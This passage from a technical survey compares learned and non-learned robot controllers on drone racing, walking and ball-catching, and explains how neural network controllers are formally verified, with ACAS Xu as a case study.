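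The algorithm can also raise false alarms. It may count a large plastic bag as an obstacle because the bag has a surface, and it classifies a ramp that rises by more than 10 degrees as an obstacle too. Raising the threshold would stop it from flagging the ramp, but it would then miss more low obstacles that only one beam hits.

The proofs do not limit the number of false alarms, because they leave out the later steps of the algorithm that remove false alarms. When the simulated car passed a vehicle in the next lane, the safety program caused some unnecessary braking, which had little effect on the car's speed. But this was a single scenario, starting at 1 metre per second. On a motorway, the same braking could cause a rear-end collision, so a detector that never misses an obstacle could still make driving more dangerous.

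### Statistical guarantees for learned perception

Neural networks can recognise much of what lidar geometry leaves out. Conformal prediction gives a limited guarantee for them without defining what a pedestrian looks like. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) explains that the method works with any model and any distribution of data. For a network that estimates distances from camera images, it could work as follows:

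1. Engineers collect 999 images that played no part in training, measure the true distances and record by how much the network overestimates each one.
2. They sort these errors and take the 990th smallest, which might be 1.8 metres.
3. The car subtracts 1.8 metres from every new estimate.

If the new image comes from the same conditions as the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The error therefore exceeds 1.8 metres at most 1 per cent of the time, regardless of how the network works.

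The 1 per cent is an average over all conditions. If a tenth of the images were taken at night, the network could stay within the bound on every daytime image and exceed it on 10 per cent of the night images. The bound also applies only to obstacles that the network reports, since a lorry it has missed has no estimated distance to correct. Engineers can use a similar calibration to limit the share of missed obstacles, but the network will then usually report more obstacles that aren't there.

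The ranking argument requires exchangeable errors, meaning that their order carries no information. Errors on successive video frames are not exchangeable, because a network that misjudges a lorry in one frame will probably misjudge it in the next. A simple remedy is to divide the permitted risk among the frames. For a total risk of 1 per cent over 100 frames, each frame is allowed a risk of 0.01 per cent, and calibration then needs at least 9,999 independent examples. If every error beyond the bound were catastrophic, a system running at ten frames a second would need about 36 trillion examples to match aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* uses a method that gives tighter bounds for whole trajectories, but the method still needs representative data.

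*Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control* (2025) uses such a bound to support a safety proof. It bounds the error of a learned model of the plant and designs a controller that tolerates errors that large. The guarantee holds with a chosen probability over a limited period, whereas a machine in an invariant set stays safe indefinitely if the proof's assumptions hold. Researchers are also applying the approach to perception, as in *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader-Follower Multi-Robot Systems* (2026).

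A conformal guarantee no longer holds when conditions differ from those in the calibration data, for example in a new city, in snow or with a dirty lens. Changing the controller can also break the guarantee, because people may react differently to the car, and its camera will then record scenes that were rare during calibration. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) addresses planning in surroundings that react to the robot, using a form of conformal prediction designed to withstand adversarial changes.

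Adaptive versions of the method widen the bound after an error and narrow it after a run of correct estimates. They require the true distance soon after each estimate, and they control only the long-run share of errors. When it starts to snow, the car could still crash before the bound has widened enough.

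## What performance is lost without learning

The proof about the lidar detector limited its car to 64 km/h. Replacing a network can also reduce performance before anyone attempts a proof, if the non-learned controller is worse at the task, as FastPlanner was at avoiding a pole and the H∞ law was at balancing a pole. The size of the loss depends on the task and on how much effort the researchers put into tuning the non-learned controller.

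### Drone racing in 2023

In drone racing, a quadrotor has to fly through a series of gates in a fixed order as fast as possible. Song, Romero and colleagues (2023), in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, compared three controllers on the same track:

- **Trajectory tracking.** A computer first spends hours calculating the fastest possible flight, which fixes where the drone should be at every moment. An MPC controller then follows this schedule.
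- **Contouring control.** This form of MPC follows a path without a schedule. In every cycle it looks for commands that take the drone as far along the path as possible without straying too far from it.
- **RL.** A small network flies without any planned path. At each step of its training it received

reward = previous distance to the gate − current distance to the gate − 0.01 · rotation rate

A collision cost 10 points, and finishing the race earned 10.

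All three controllers were based on the same simple model of the drone. RL training could also vary the thrust and drag at random (domain randomisation), which prepares the network for a drone that differs from the model. Song and colleagues tested each controller from 50 starting positions in a simulator that used the simple model with some random changes, then in one with realistic aerodynamics, and finally on a real drone. The table gives the average lap time and success rate.

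| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulation | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic simulation | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

Trajectory tracking was the fastest method when the model was nearly right, but it crashed the real drone immediately after launch. The fastest possible flight uses all the available thrust all the time, so a drone that falls behind schedule has no spare thrust to catch up. The MPC controller still steers it towards its scheduled position, which can make it cut a corner and hit a gate.

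Earlier researchers had avoided this by planning with less thrust than the drone could deliver. In their flights, which Song and colleagues quote but did not repeat, the tracking controller succeeded every time with a lap time of 6.12 seconds, 14 per cent longer than the RL policy's. The RL policy, however, failed in 15 per cent of its runs. On these figures, the slowed controller looks like the better choice for a machine that must not crash. Song and colleagues did not report whether a slowed RL policy would also have succeeded every time.

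On a more powerful drone, an RL policy completed all 15 of its test laps and reached 108 km/h. In separate races, it beat three champion human pilots. A motion-capture system in the flight hall gave the policy almost exact positions, which the pilots did not have, so these results concern control, not perception.

### Why the racing policy won

Song and colleagues considered two explanations. RL might be better at optimising a given objective, or it might be optimising a better objective.

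To test the first, they trained a network to minimise the tracking controller's penalty on squared deviations from the schedule. The network followed the schedule less closely than MPC. Both flew the optimal lap of 4.9 seconds with the simple model, and both failed with realistic aerodynamics. RL was therefore no better than MPC at this objective.

One experiment tested the effect of the objective by training two networks with the same RL algorithm, both without domain randomisation. One network learned to follow a schedule, and the other learned to make progress towards the gates. With realistic aerodynamics, the schedule-following network failed, while the other passed every gate. The successful network flew closer to the centre of each gate, so small errors did less harm.

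The gain therefore came from optimising the task itself instead of a path that stood in for it. An MPC solver could not use the gate reward directly, because it has only milliseconds to improve a plan in small steps and can get stuck on a bad plan with a reward of this shape. RL searches in advance, in simulation.

Engineers can also search in advance for the gains of an explicit control law instead of training a network. They fly the law thousands of times in simulation with different gains, score each flight on the task and keep the gains that score best. Song and colleagues did not try this, and a formula with a few gains might be too rigid for racing.

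### Giving both controllers the same advantages

Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, tuned an explicit law in this way for an easier task, following smooth looping paths entirely in simulation. Their non-learned controller was geometric, with two loops and eight gains. The first loop converts the position error into a desired acceleration, which determines how the drone should tilt, and the second rotates the drone to that tilt. The RL network had three layers of 256 units.

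They found three asymmetries in earlier comparisons that favoured RL:

- **The objective.** RL training maximises a score that describes the task. Engineers usually tune a geometric controller by hand until it flies well enough.
- **The data.** Engineers often choose the gains while the drone hovers, because a crash is less likely, and then keep them for fast flight. Some RL policies trained on the kind of fast trajectories that the test contained.
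- **The preview.** A geometric controller is supposed to use the planned acceleration and rotation, so that it can start a turn before an error has built up. Several comparisons left these terms out or put an integral term in their place, while some RL policies received the upcoming waypoints.

In four of the earlier RL papers that Kunapuli and colleagues surveyed, researchers optimised the network for the objective but did not do the same for the geometric controller. In one of these four papers, the network also had an advantage in data and preview.

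To remove the asymmetries, Kunapuli and colleagues used an automatic search to choose the geometric controller's eight gains. They gave both controllers the same reward, the same kind of trajectories and the same preview of ten future waypoints. On a drone with a rigid arm, the search reduced the geometric controller's average position error from 0.167 metres with hand-tuned gains to 0.136 metres. Removing preview had a much larger effect, raising the RL controller's error from 0.117 to 0.406 metres, so a comparison in which only one controller has preview may mostly measure the value of preview.

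Over 1,000 flights with an ordinary quadrotor, the average error was 0.119 metres for RL and 0.158 metres for the geometric controller. Each flight began with the drone up to half a metre off course along each axis and facing a random direction. RL corrected this faster but remained slightly off the path, while the geometric controller took longer and then settled almost exactly on it. The comparison would therefore depend on flight length, with longer flights favouring the geometric controller.

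Kunapuli and colleagues conclude that the geometric controller earns a higher overall reward than RL. This held for the drone with the arm, where the geometric controller scored 13.8 out of 15 and RL scored 13.6, but on the ordinary quadrotor RL scored higher, 14.2 to 13.4.

### When there is little time to react

If RL recovers faster, it should have a larger advantage in tasks that end before a slower controller settles. Kunapuli and colleagues tested this by throwing balls for the drone with the arm to catch. Both controllers had been optimised to move to a fixed point and hover there. The table shows the percentage of balls caught.

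| Time until the catch | RL | Geometric control |
|---|---|---|
| 0.79 s | 65 | 30 |
| 1.09 s | 100 | 37 |
| 1.53 s | 100 | 49 |
| 1.99 s | 99 | 97 |

With two seconds' notice the difference almost disappears, but with 1.5 seconds the geometric controller misses half the balls. One possible reason is that it observes the drone's centre of mass, whereas the RL controller in the table observes the end of the arm. Kunapuli and colleagues therefore trained another network that observed only the centre of mass. It caught 72 per cent of the balls at the shortest notice, so they suspect that the fixed two-loop structure slows the geometric controller down.

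A geometric controller reacts to its current error and doesn't plan the quickest way to a point. MPC does plan and might have caught more balls, but it was not tested. The table shows only what one simple explicit law loses, and the best non-learned controller may lose less.

### Errors in the model

On the racetrack, RL coped better than MPC with a drone that differed from the model. Kunapuli and colleagues found the opposite in one case. They optimised both controllers in a simulator whose motors responded instantly and had no individual limits, then tested them with motors that took time to speed up and had individual limits. The table shows the average position error in metres.

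| Motors during tuning | RL | Geometric control |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified | 0.856 | 0.234 |
| Realistic | 0.164 | 0.183 |

The network tuned on simplified motors failed on realistic ones, while the geometric controller lost only about five centimetres of accuracy. Kunapuli and colleagues think the network had learned to switch the motors abruptly between extremes, which a motor with any delay cannot do. The geometric controller has only eight gains, which leaves much less room to exploit a fault in the simulator.

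When the drone's mass, inertia and thrust were also varied at random, the RL controllers kept their error at about 0.12 metres, while the geometric controllers tuned with little or no variation stayed at about 0.16 metres. Tuning the geometric controller over a wider range of drones made it worse, because no single set of gains suited them all.

A network can therefore adapt to a wide range of conditions if its training covers them, but it may fail badly in conditions that its training left out. The racing policy handled aerodynamics that were absent from its training, so not every omission causes a failure, but nobody knew in advance which omissions would. Kunapuli and colleagues did not fly a real drone or repeat the earlier papers' experiments.

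### Walking with a few sine waves

*An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks* asks how much of a walking controller is needed at all. In it, Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023) move each joint of a robot with an oscillator:

q(t) = a · sin(θ(t) + φ) + b

Here q is the target angle of the joint. The phase θ advances at one rate while the sine is positive and at another while it is negative, so a leg can swing forward quickly and push back slowly. An optimiser chooses a, φ and b for each joint and the two rates for the whole robot. A robot with eight joints needs fewer than 25 numbers. The formula does not depend on the robot's posture or surroundings, although a simple feedback loop at each joint measures the angle and moves the joint towards the target.

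The researchers compared the oscillators with SAC, a widely used RL algorithm, on five standard simulated robots. The rewards depend mostly on how far the robot moves forward.

| Simulated robot | SAC | Oscillators |
|---|---|---|
| Ant (four legs) | 4,514 | 1,235 |
| Half-cheetah | 10,538 | 2,400 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 4,039 | 1,241 |
| Walker (two legs) | 3,192 | 1,508 |
| Swimmer | 240 | 356 |

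Apart from the swimmer, the oscillators reached between 23 and 47 per cent of SAC's score. Three times as much searching raised this to between 38 and 78 per cent. Learning therefore gained a lot on these tasks, at least in simulation. (On some simulated tasks, programs written by language models and decision trees extracted from networks have come closer to RL.)

SAC walked faster than the oscillators in simulation but slower on a real robot, a cat-sized quadruped with springs in its joints. SAC's policy dropped from 0.81 metres per second in simulation to 0.04 in reality because its jerky commands did not suit the real motors. The oscillators slowed from 0.55 to 0.36 metres per second, but that was still the fastest walk anyone had recorded for that robot. Raffin and colleagues deliberately trained SAC without domain randomisation or a carefully designed reward, two things developers normally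 use to prevent such failures. Their result therefore shows how much RL's performance on real machines depends on that engineering, not that RL cannot make this robot walk.

The oscillators also kept working when a sensor failed, because they did not use it. SAC's score fell quickly when the researchers added noise to a single sensor. A second SAC policy, trained with the noise, performed much better, so the first depended on a measurement it didn't need. But a controller that ignores the robot's posture cannot react to a push or get up after a fall, and Raffin and colleagues recommend adding feedback for real use.

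### Stairs, slippery floors and hybrids

On uneven ground, a robot has to respond to unexpected contacts. *RL-augmented Adaptive Model Predictive Control for Bipedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (Kamohara, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a simulated two-legged robot that had no camera. Its MPC controller treats the robot as one rigid block with massless legs, and fixes the step rhythm and the shape of each foot's path. In the hybrid version, an RL network adjusts the MPC problem 100 times a second by correcting the predicted acceleration of the body, reshaping the foot's path and changing the step length. MPC then solves the adjusted problem as usual.

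On the easiest version of each terrain, MPC alone succeeded in at least 99 per cent of trials, which left the network almost no room to improve the success rate. On stairs with 10-centimetre steps, the hybrid succeeded in 86 per cent of trials, RL alone in 15 per cent and MPC alone in 1 per cent. On a floor with patches where the friction coefficient fell to 0.1, the hybrid succeeded in every trial and MPC alone in 19 per cent.

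Further tests on the stairs suggest that the gap comes largely from the path of the foot. The robot succeeded in 74 per cent of trials with a network that adjusted only this path, but in at most 2 per cent with networks that adjusted only the acceleration, the timing or both. The unadjusted MPC lifted each foot 10 centimetres, exactly the height of the steps, and the network added up to 10 centimetres more when a foot landed on a stair.

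An engineer could also have set a higher foot lift by hand, but Kamohara and colleagues report no such test. Their figures therefore probably exaggerate what MPC loses without learning, much as hand-tuned gains did in the quadrotor comparisons. RL alone could probably also do better than 15 per cent, because the policy tested used the simulator's stock rewards for walking.

Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Residual MPC*, added a network to the output of MPC instead of its input. The torque at each leg joint of the MIT Humanoid, a robot that weighs about 25 kilograms, is

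τ = τ_MPC + λ · τ_network

where λ is a small factor such as 0.1. In simulation, the combination extended the range of forward speeds that the robot could follow by about 78 per cent over MPC alone. The gains were smaller for walking sideways (12 per cent) and turning (9 per cent).

MPC alone did worse partly because the robot's knees collided in fast turns. The designers had left self-collisions out of the optimisation to save computing time. RL training penalised such collisions, and the network avoided them by raising the robot's body and changing how the legs swung.

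A network trained without MPC followed a similar range of speeds, but by tapping its feet rapidly and gliding across the floor. Jeon and colleagues think this gait exploited errors in the simulator's contact physics and would be unlikely to work on a real robot. The combined controller walked forwards, sideways and in turns on the real robot, although the team avoided demanding tests that might have damaged it.

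Where the network enters the control loop affects what can be proved about the controller. Jeon and colleagues add the network's torque after the optimisation, so the total torque can break constraints that the MPC plan satisfied. Just before a foot landed, the network's torque pointed almost exactly against the MPC torque. In Kamohara and colleagues' design, the network changes the model used for planning. The final plan still satisfies the constraints, but a proof that relied on the original model would no longer apply.

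In a third arrangement, the network mainly chooses when feet leave the ground and where the robot should go. *RL-Augmented MPC for Non-Gaited Legged and Hybrid Locomotion* (Patrizi, Rizzardo and colleagues, 2026) uses this arrangement because contact timing is a combinatorial problem that MPC often cannot solve fast enough. If each of four feet can be on or off the ground at each of ten future moments, there are 2⁴⁰ possible schedules, about a trillion. Designers of pure MPC therefore usually fix the rhythm in advance. Patrizi and colleagues instead use the network to produce irregular steps as the situation requires, and MPC to work out the forces and movements. They trained their network in simulation without domain randomisation, then transferred it to Centauro, a 120-kilogram robot with wheels on its legs.

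A verifier might be able to ignore how such a network produces schedules and assume it could output any schedule. That would work only if the MPC layer could keep the robot upright under every schedule or reject the dangerous ones, and nobody has proved this for Centauro.

### Handling objects

Manipulation involves even more contacts than walking, because fingers, objects and surfaces keep touching and separating. Most MPC solvers improve a plan by calculating how a small change would affect the objective. If a robot's hand is ten centimetres from a box, slightly changing the hand's movement doesn't move the box at all, so the solver can't tell from this calculation that pushing the box would help.

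Sampling-based MPC avoids this calculation and still needs no learning. Keshavarz, Ramirez-Serrano and Khadiv (2025), in *Control of Legged Robots using Model Predictive Optimized Path Integral*, applied it to a simulated four-legged robot. In each cycle, the controller works as follows:

1. It generates ten random variations of its current plan and runs each one in a physics simulator.
2. It shifts the random variations towards the plans with the lowest cost and repeats the process, for 30 simulated plans in three rounds.
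3. It averages the plans, giving each a weight proportional to e^(−cost/λ), where a smaller λ gives the cheapest plans more influence.

The robot climbed onto a 45-centimetre-high box, although its body is only 27 centimetres above the ground when it walks. It also pushed a 3.5-kilogram box to a target about two metres away along each axis. A simpler version that tried all 30 plans in a single round failed at both tasks.

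These results show that a controller can find useful contacts without a neural network. But Keshavarz and colleagues compared only versions of MPC, so the results don't measure how much performance is lost without learning. The controller also predicted with a physics simulator and was tested in simulation, so its model was probably far better than it would be on a real robot. Nothing guarantees that any of its 30 random plans is safe.

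Handling one box of known size and mass is also much simpler than unloading and reloading a dishwasher full of crockery, which Figure reports its networks have done. A sampling controller would need to know the shape, mass, friction and position of every item before it could simulate a plan. Much of the advantage of learning in manipulation probably comes from the ability to handle objects that nobody has modelled, and better optimisation would not provide that ability.

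### The gap by task

The table brings the measurements together. Errors are average distances from the planned path, and percentages are success rates.

| Task | Without learning | With learning | Gap | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a smooth flight path (simulation) | 0.158 m | 0.119 m | small | RL recovers faster, geometric control settles more exactly |
| Catching a ball with 2 s notice (simulation) | 97% | 99% | negligible | both have time to settle |
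| Catching a ball with 0.8 s notice (simulation) | 30% | 65% | large | two-loop structure reacts slowly |
| Racing with full thrust (real drone) | 50%, 5.54 s | 85%, 5.35 s | large in reliability | MPC optimises a path, RL the race itself |
| Racing with thrust held back (real drone) | 100%, 6.12 s | not reported | 14% in lap time against RL at full thrust | spare thrust for corrections |
| Steady walking (real quadruped with springs) | 0.36 m/s | 0.04 m/s | reversed | RL trained without domain randomisation |
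| Easiest terrains, two legs (simulation) | 99–100% | 99–100% (hybrid) | none | fixed steps are good enough |
| 10 cm stairs, two legs (simulation) | 1% | 15% (RL), 86% (hybrid) | large, probably overstated | fixed foot path |
| Handling varied objects | no comparable result | company demonstration | unmeasured, probably large | many contacts, unmodelled objects |

The researchers tuned the non-learned controllers in these comparisons for performance but verified none of them, so nothing was proved about collisions or falls. Designing them to be verified would reduce performance further. To guarantee that the racing drone never hits a gate, a designer would have to bound the errors in thrust, drag, battery voltage and position, then plan for the worst combination. The 6.12-second lap included no allowance for that worst case, so a verified controller would probably take longer still.

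## Verifying the neural network instead of replacing it

Replacing the network reduces performance on stairs, on a racetrack and probably in a kitchen. If engineers could prove that the network itself is safe, they could keep that performance and would have much less reason to replace it. Tools for such proofs exist, but so far they work only on networks far smaller than the ones that now control cars and humanoid robots.

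### Bounding the output of two neurons

A verifier passes a range of inputs through the network at once and calculates a range that must contain every output. It works with ranges because it has to cover infinitely many inputs and can't run the network on each one.

The two-neuron network that copies the stick's control law is small enough to do this by hand:

u = −4 + max(0, 4 − 8x) − max(0, −4 − 8x)

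Suppose the lean x can be anything from −1 to 1, and the specification requires the correction u to stay between −4 and 4, because the hand can't deliver more. The network meets this specification. Interval bound propagation, the simplest way to check it, goes neuron by neuron:

1. The input to the first neuron, 4 − 8x, lies between −4 and 12, so its output lies between 0 and 12.
2. The input to the second neuron, −4 − 8x, lies between −12 and 4, so its output lies between 0 and 4.
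3. The correction u therefore lies between −4 + 0 − 4 = −8 and −4 + 12 − 0 = 8.

This range is valid but twice as wide as the true one, so the proof fails. The upper limit of 8 combines an output of 12 from the first neuron with 0 from the second, but the first neuron outputs 12 only at x = −1, where the second outputs 4. The range is too wide because the method treats each appearance of x as a separate variable. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) calls this the dependency problem.

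Linear bound propagation loses less because it keeps x in the formulas. It encloses the bent output of each neuron between two straight lines. For x between −1 and 1, the first neuron's output is never above 6 − 6x and the second neuron's is never below −3 − 6x, so

u ≤ −4 + (6 − 6x) − (−3 − 6x) = 5

The same calculation from below gives −5. That is closer, but the specification says 4.

Branch and bound closes the gap by splitting the problem into cases. Here, splitting on whether the second neuron is on, meaning its output is above zero, is enough.

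- If it is on, x is below −0.5. The first neuron must then be on as well, and u = −4 + (4 − 8x) − (−4 − 8x) = 4.
- If it is off, x is at least −0.5. The first neuron's output lies between 0 and 8, so u lies between −4 and 4.

Both cases meet the specification, which completes the proof. In a larger network, the verifier keeps splitting the cases it can't settle, and it stops if it finds an actual input that breaks the specification. With n neurons there can be 2ⁿ cases. Tight bounds let the verifier settle most of them in groups, but no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, note that verification is NP-complete for piecewise-linear networks.

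### Errors that grow with every cycle

A proof that u stays between −4 and 4 doesn't show that the stick stays up. For that, the verifier has to follow the lean through many control cycles. With a period of 0.1 seconds,

next x = 1.35x + 0.117u

As long as the lean stays within 0.5, the network outputs u = −8x and the lean shrinks to 42 per cent of its previous size each cycle.

Suppose the verifier starts with a lean within ±0.01 and separately calculates that the correction u is within ±0.08. If it combines the two ranges, it has to allow for a lean and a correction that push in the same direction, so the calculated range for the lean becomes 2.28 times as wide each cycle. After five cycles, or half a second, that range is ±0.62, while the real lean is within ±0.00013. The calculated range is now too wide to show that the loop is stable, even though it provably is.

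Keeping track of the relation u = −8x removes the error completely in this example because everything in it is linear. With a nonlinear plant and neurons that switch on and off, some error remains in each cycle, and the next cycle can magnify it. Mitsch writes in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* that in practice this limits such guarantees to seconds at most, which is of little use for a flight of several hours. The verifier can also treat the whole run as one large network with a copy of the controller for every cycle, but 100 cycles of a 64-neuron controller then become a problem with 6,400 neurons.

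One remedy is to cut the task into short pieces. Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues did this in *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (2021) for a simulated model racing car with four state variables and a lidar that measures 1,081 distances. They trained a separate network for each of five kinds of track segment, such as a straight or a sharp left turn. For each segment, they proved that a car entering within a certain set of states leaves within another set without touching a wall, and that this exit set fits within the entry set of whatever segment comes next. The car can therefore complete any track built from those five kinds of segment, however long. Another network identifies the current segment from the lidar readings, and the proof allows for its errors. The proof relies on the walls having known shapes, which let the researchers calculate what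 the lidar would measure.

Mitsch proposes verifying the network without following the trajectory. A theorem prover first verifies a rule like the one for the accelerating car. The verifier then only has to show that the network never breaks that rule, which takes one pass through the network instead of hundreds. Teuber and colleagues checked their cruise-control and aircraft networks this way. But anyone who has such a rule could run a simple controller that obeys it, so the network is worth keeping only if it performs better.

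### ACAS Xu, where a network replaced a table

The best-known case in this field began with a neural network replacing a non-learned controller. The controller, ACAS Xu, keeps drones clear of other aircraft by advising them to turn. Its designers modelled encounters between two aircraft as a decision problem under uncertainty, and a computer calculated a score for every possible advisory in every situation on a grid. In flight, the original system looks up the scores and picks the best advisory without using a network.

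The table depends on seven quantities: the distance and direction of the intruder, its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. It covers five advisories: weak and strong turns to either side, and "clear of conflict". In an early prototype, the table took up more than two gigabytes, too much for certified avionics computers. To save memory, Julian, Lopez and colleagues trained neural networks in 2016 to reproduce the scores. The published set consists of 45 networks, each with six layers of 50 ReLU neurons. Together they have about 600,000 parameters and take up about 2.4 megabytes, roughly a thousandth of the table's size.

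Engineers could inspect the table entry by entry, but they could not check the neural network that replaced it that way. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a tool that extends the simplex algorithm for linear inequalities to ReLU neurons. A network with 300 of these neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so Reluplex first looks for a solution without fixing the neurons' states and splits a neuron into two cases only when it has to. The networks it verified were about ten times as large as any that earlier tools had verified.

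*Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, by Genin, Papusha and colleagues, reports that researchers have verified about 50 safety-related properties of ACAS Xu. One is that the network raises no alert if the intruder is distant and much slower. A network that has advised a weak left turn should also either continue with that advice or report "clear of conflict" if the aircraft are far apart vertically, but the tool Reluplex found an input for which the network did neither. Some other queries timed out.

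These properties do not guarantee that the aircraft won't collide. In 2019, Julian and Kochenderfer checked whether collisions were possible by combining bounds on the networks' outputs with a reachability analysis of both aircraft. They proved that networks inspired by ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu, were safe as long as the aircraft's motion stayed within narrow limits. When they relaxed these limits, they found potentially unsafe encounters.

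Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran then analysed the published ACAS Xu networks in 2022. They started from collision states and worked backwards to find which earlier states could lead to them. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows every advisory at once and an intruder that only flies straight ahead, all of which favour the system. They still found encounters in which the networks steer the aircraft into a collision. Five years of proofs about the networks' inputs and outputs had not revealed this fault, which could lie in the compression or in the early table that the networks imitate.

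In December 2020 the American body RTCA published a standard for ACAS Xu that is based on tables. The neural networks are now used mainly as a benchmark for verification tools. In 2021 Damour, De Grancey and colleagues proposed using the networks in most situations and the table wherever the networks can't be trusted to agree with it. The aircraft would carry only those parts of the table, which would save much of the memory the full table needs, but engineers would have to certify the table excerpts, the networks and the switch between them.

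### When the proof fails because the controller is bad

Genin and colleagues also trained a much smaller network for a simplified game. Two aircraft fly towards each other at equal speed and control only their vertical acceleration. One of them, the intruder, tries to hit the other but can accelerate only three quarters as hard. The network has 32 hidden neurons, and the game has three state variables: relative altitude, relative vertical speed and the time until the aircraft meet.

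The researchers divided these states into 23.2 million cells. In most of them the next command doesn't decide the outcome, but in about 185,000 critical cells the aircraft can escape, whatever the intruder does, only if the network gives the right command now. The verifier proved the network safe in about 21,400 of these critical cells, or 12 per cent.

In over 90 per cent of the remaining cells, the verifier found a specific state in which the network's command broke the safety condition, so loose bounds explain little of this failure. The condition was somewhat stricter than necessary, so not every such state leads to a collision. But random test flights would have made the network look much safer, since only 9.9 per cent of them entered a critical cell.

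### Training the certificate together with the controller

With a Lyapunov function or an invariant set, checking a single cycle proves a property for all time, which avoids the growing errors. Finding one by hand is difficult for a learned controller, so researchers train a second network to serve as the certificate. For safety, the certificate is a function B that is at least zero in all starting states, is negative in all unsafe states, and cannot fall below zero while the loop runs.

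*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) describes the usual procedure. A learner proposes the controller and B, and a verifier looks for a state in which one of the conditions fails. Any such state is added to the training data and the learner tries again, until the verifier finds no more or time runs out. Checking B on a grid has the same exponential growth in computation as Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. The paper therefore proposes checking B during operation, only for states the machine could soon reach. This takes much less computation, but it gives a warning during operation instead of a proof before the machine starts.

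Harapanahalli and colleagues went further and proved in advance that a simulated drone with ten state variables is contracting, which means that the distance between any two trajectories of the closed loop shrinks exponentially. A drone that starts away from its planned path therefore converges to it. The controller is a network with 64 hidden neurons, and a second network of the same size defines how to measure the distance between trajectories.

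The method puts the linear bounds into the training objective instead of verifying the network after training. When the objective reaches zero, the bounds prove contraction for the whole region, not just for sampled states. The last step checks a 10 × 10 matrix whose entries are known only as ranges. Trying every combination of extreme entries would take 2¹⁰⁰ checks, but a theorem from 1994 reduces this to 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Training took 644 seconds on a desktop computer and covered positions within 10 metres of the centre and tilts of up to 22.5 degrees.

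A grid with 100 points per variable would have needed 10²⁰ cells for this drone, so learned certificates can handle plants with too many variables for the grid method. But the theorem applies only while the drone stays inside the region, and it doesn't guarantee that the drone will stay there. In simulation, some trajectories left the region and came back. The proof also doesn't account for motor limits or obstacles.

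### Repairing a controller that fails

If verification fails, the obvious response is to retrain the network, but this changes its behaviour everywhere and may create new faults. Blocking the last command before the accident often comes too late, as with the car that is already too fast to stop. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, use the failed proof itself to find out where to intervene:

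1. The verifier calculates which states the machine can reach, cycle by cycle, until some of them could become unsafe.
2. The repair program searches for a different command that keeps those states safe. If there is none, it goes back one cycle and searches for an earlier change that is safe for one cycle longer.
3. A solver chooses commands that satisfy all the requirements found so far and stay close to the original ones.
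4. The verifier starts again from the first cycle that the changes affect.

Kresse and colleagues train their controllers like neural networks, but the controllers run as logic circuits that divide the state space into cells and give one fixed command in each. This makes them easier to verify and repair, because the verifier doesn't have to bound any neurons and a repair can change one cell without changing the others.

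Kresse and colleagues tested the method on spacecraft docking, a problem with four state variables from a yearly competition for verification tools. The *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025) presents that year's results for five tools on 12 benchmarks. According to Kresse and colleagues, none of the entries could certify the docking controller for the full set of starting states. Their method took between 15 and 65 minutes to certify three controllers for a larger set, over the more than 850 cycles until the craft had docked. One controller needed no repair. Before repair, the worst was safe in only 75.9 per cent of sampled runs from the starting set. The repair changed 3,309 cells, less than 0.001 per cent of the total.

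A simulated car that drives around two obstacles had no collisions in 1,000 test runs, but the verifier found a possible one after three cycles. The repair took 42 seconds and changed 39 cells. Sampled runs almost never reached some of these cells, so the danger there may have been rare or just an effect of loose bounds. Repair was also fast in a cruise-control task with two state variables, and it raised the average reward there. Retraining with information only about which states counted as collisions did not make any of the controllers safe in all test runs.

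Unless the method is given the states from which failure is unavoidable, it has to look many cycles ahead, which takes a lot of computation. Kresse and colleagues say the main open problem is handling plants with more state variables.

### Large planners and small trackers

Verification is difficult partly because of the network's size. Nath, Yin and Chou (2025), in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, trained controllers of different sizes for the same task. The larger ones followed their examples more accurately and could actually reach a smaller set of states, but the verifier calculated a larger set. For a planner with three layers of 256 neurons, the calculated set grew without limit even though the real trajectories stayed close together. A better controller can therefore be harder to certify. Nath and colleagues say closed-loop verification can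 handle up to a few hundred neurons, whereas the motion planners they wanted to use often contain millions.

This method leaves the planner out of the proof. The planner produces a path, a network with 16 hidden neurons follows it, and the verifier checks only this small network with the path held fixed. If the calculated states avoid all obstacles, the path goes into a library. At run time, the machine follows the library path closest to the one the planner proposes. For a simulated drone with 12 state variables, verifying a single five-second path took 36 minutes, which is far too slow to repeat in each new situation. In a simpler case with six state variables, however, checking stored results against new obstacle positions took about 0.12 seconds.

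Selecting paths in this way matters because a tracker can accurately follow an unsafe path. When a vision-language model planned paths for a simulated wheeled robot, only 16 per cent of 50 runs were safe with the small tracker alone. All starting states were safe when the robot used only verified paths.

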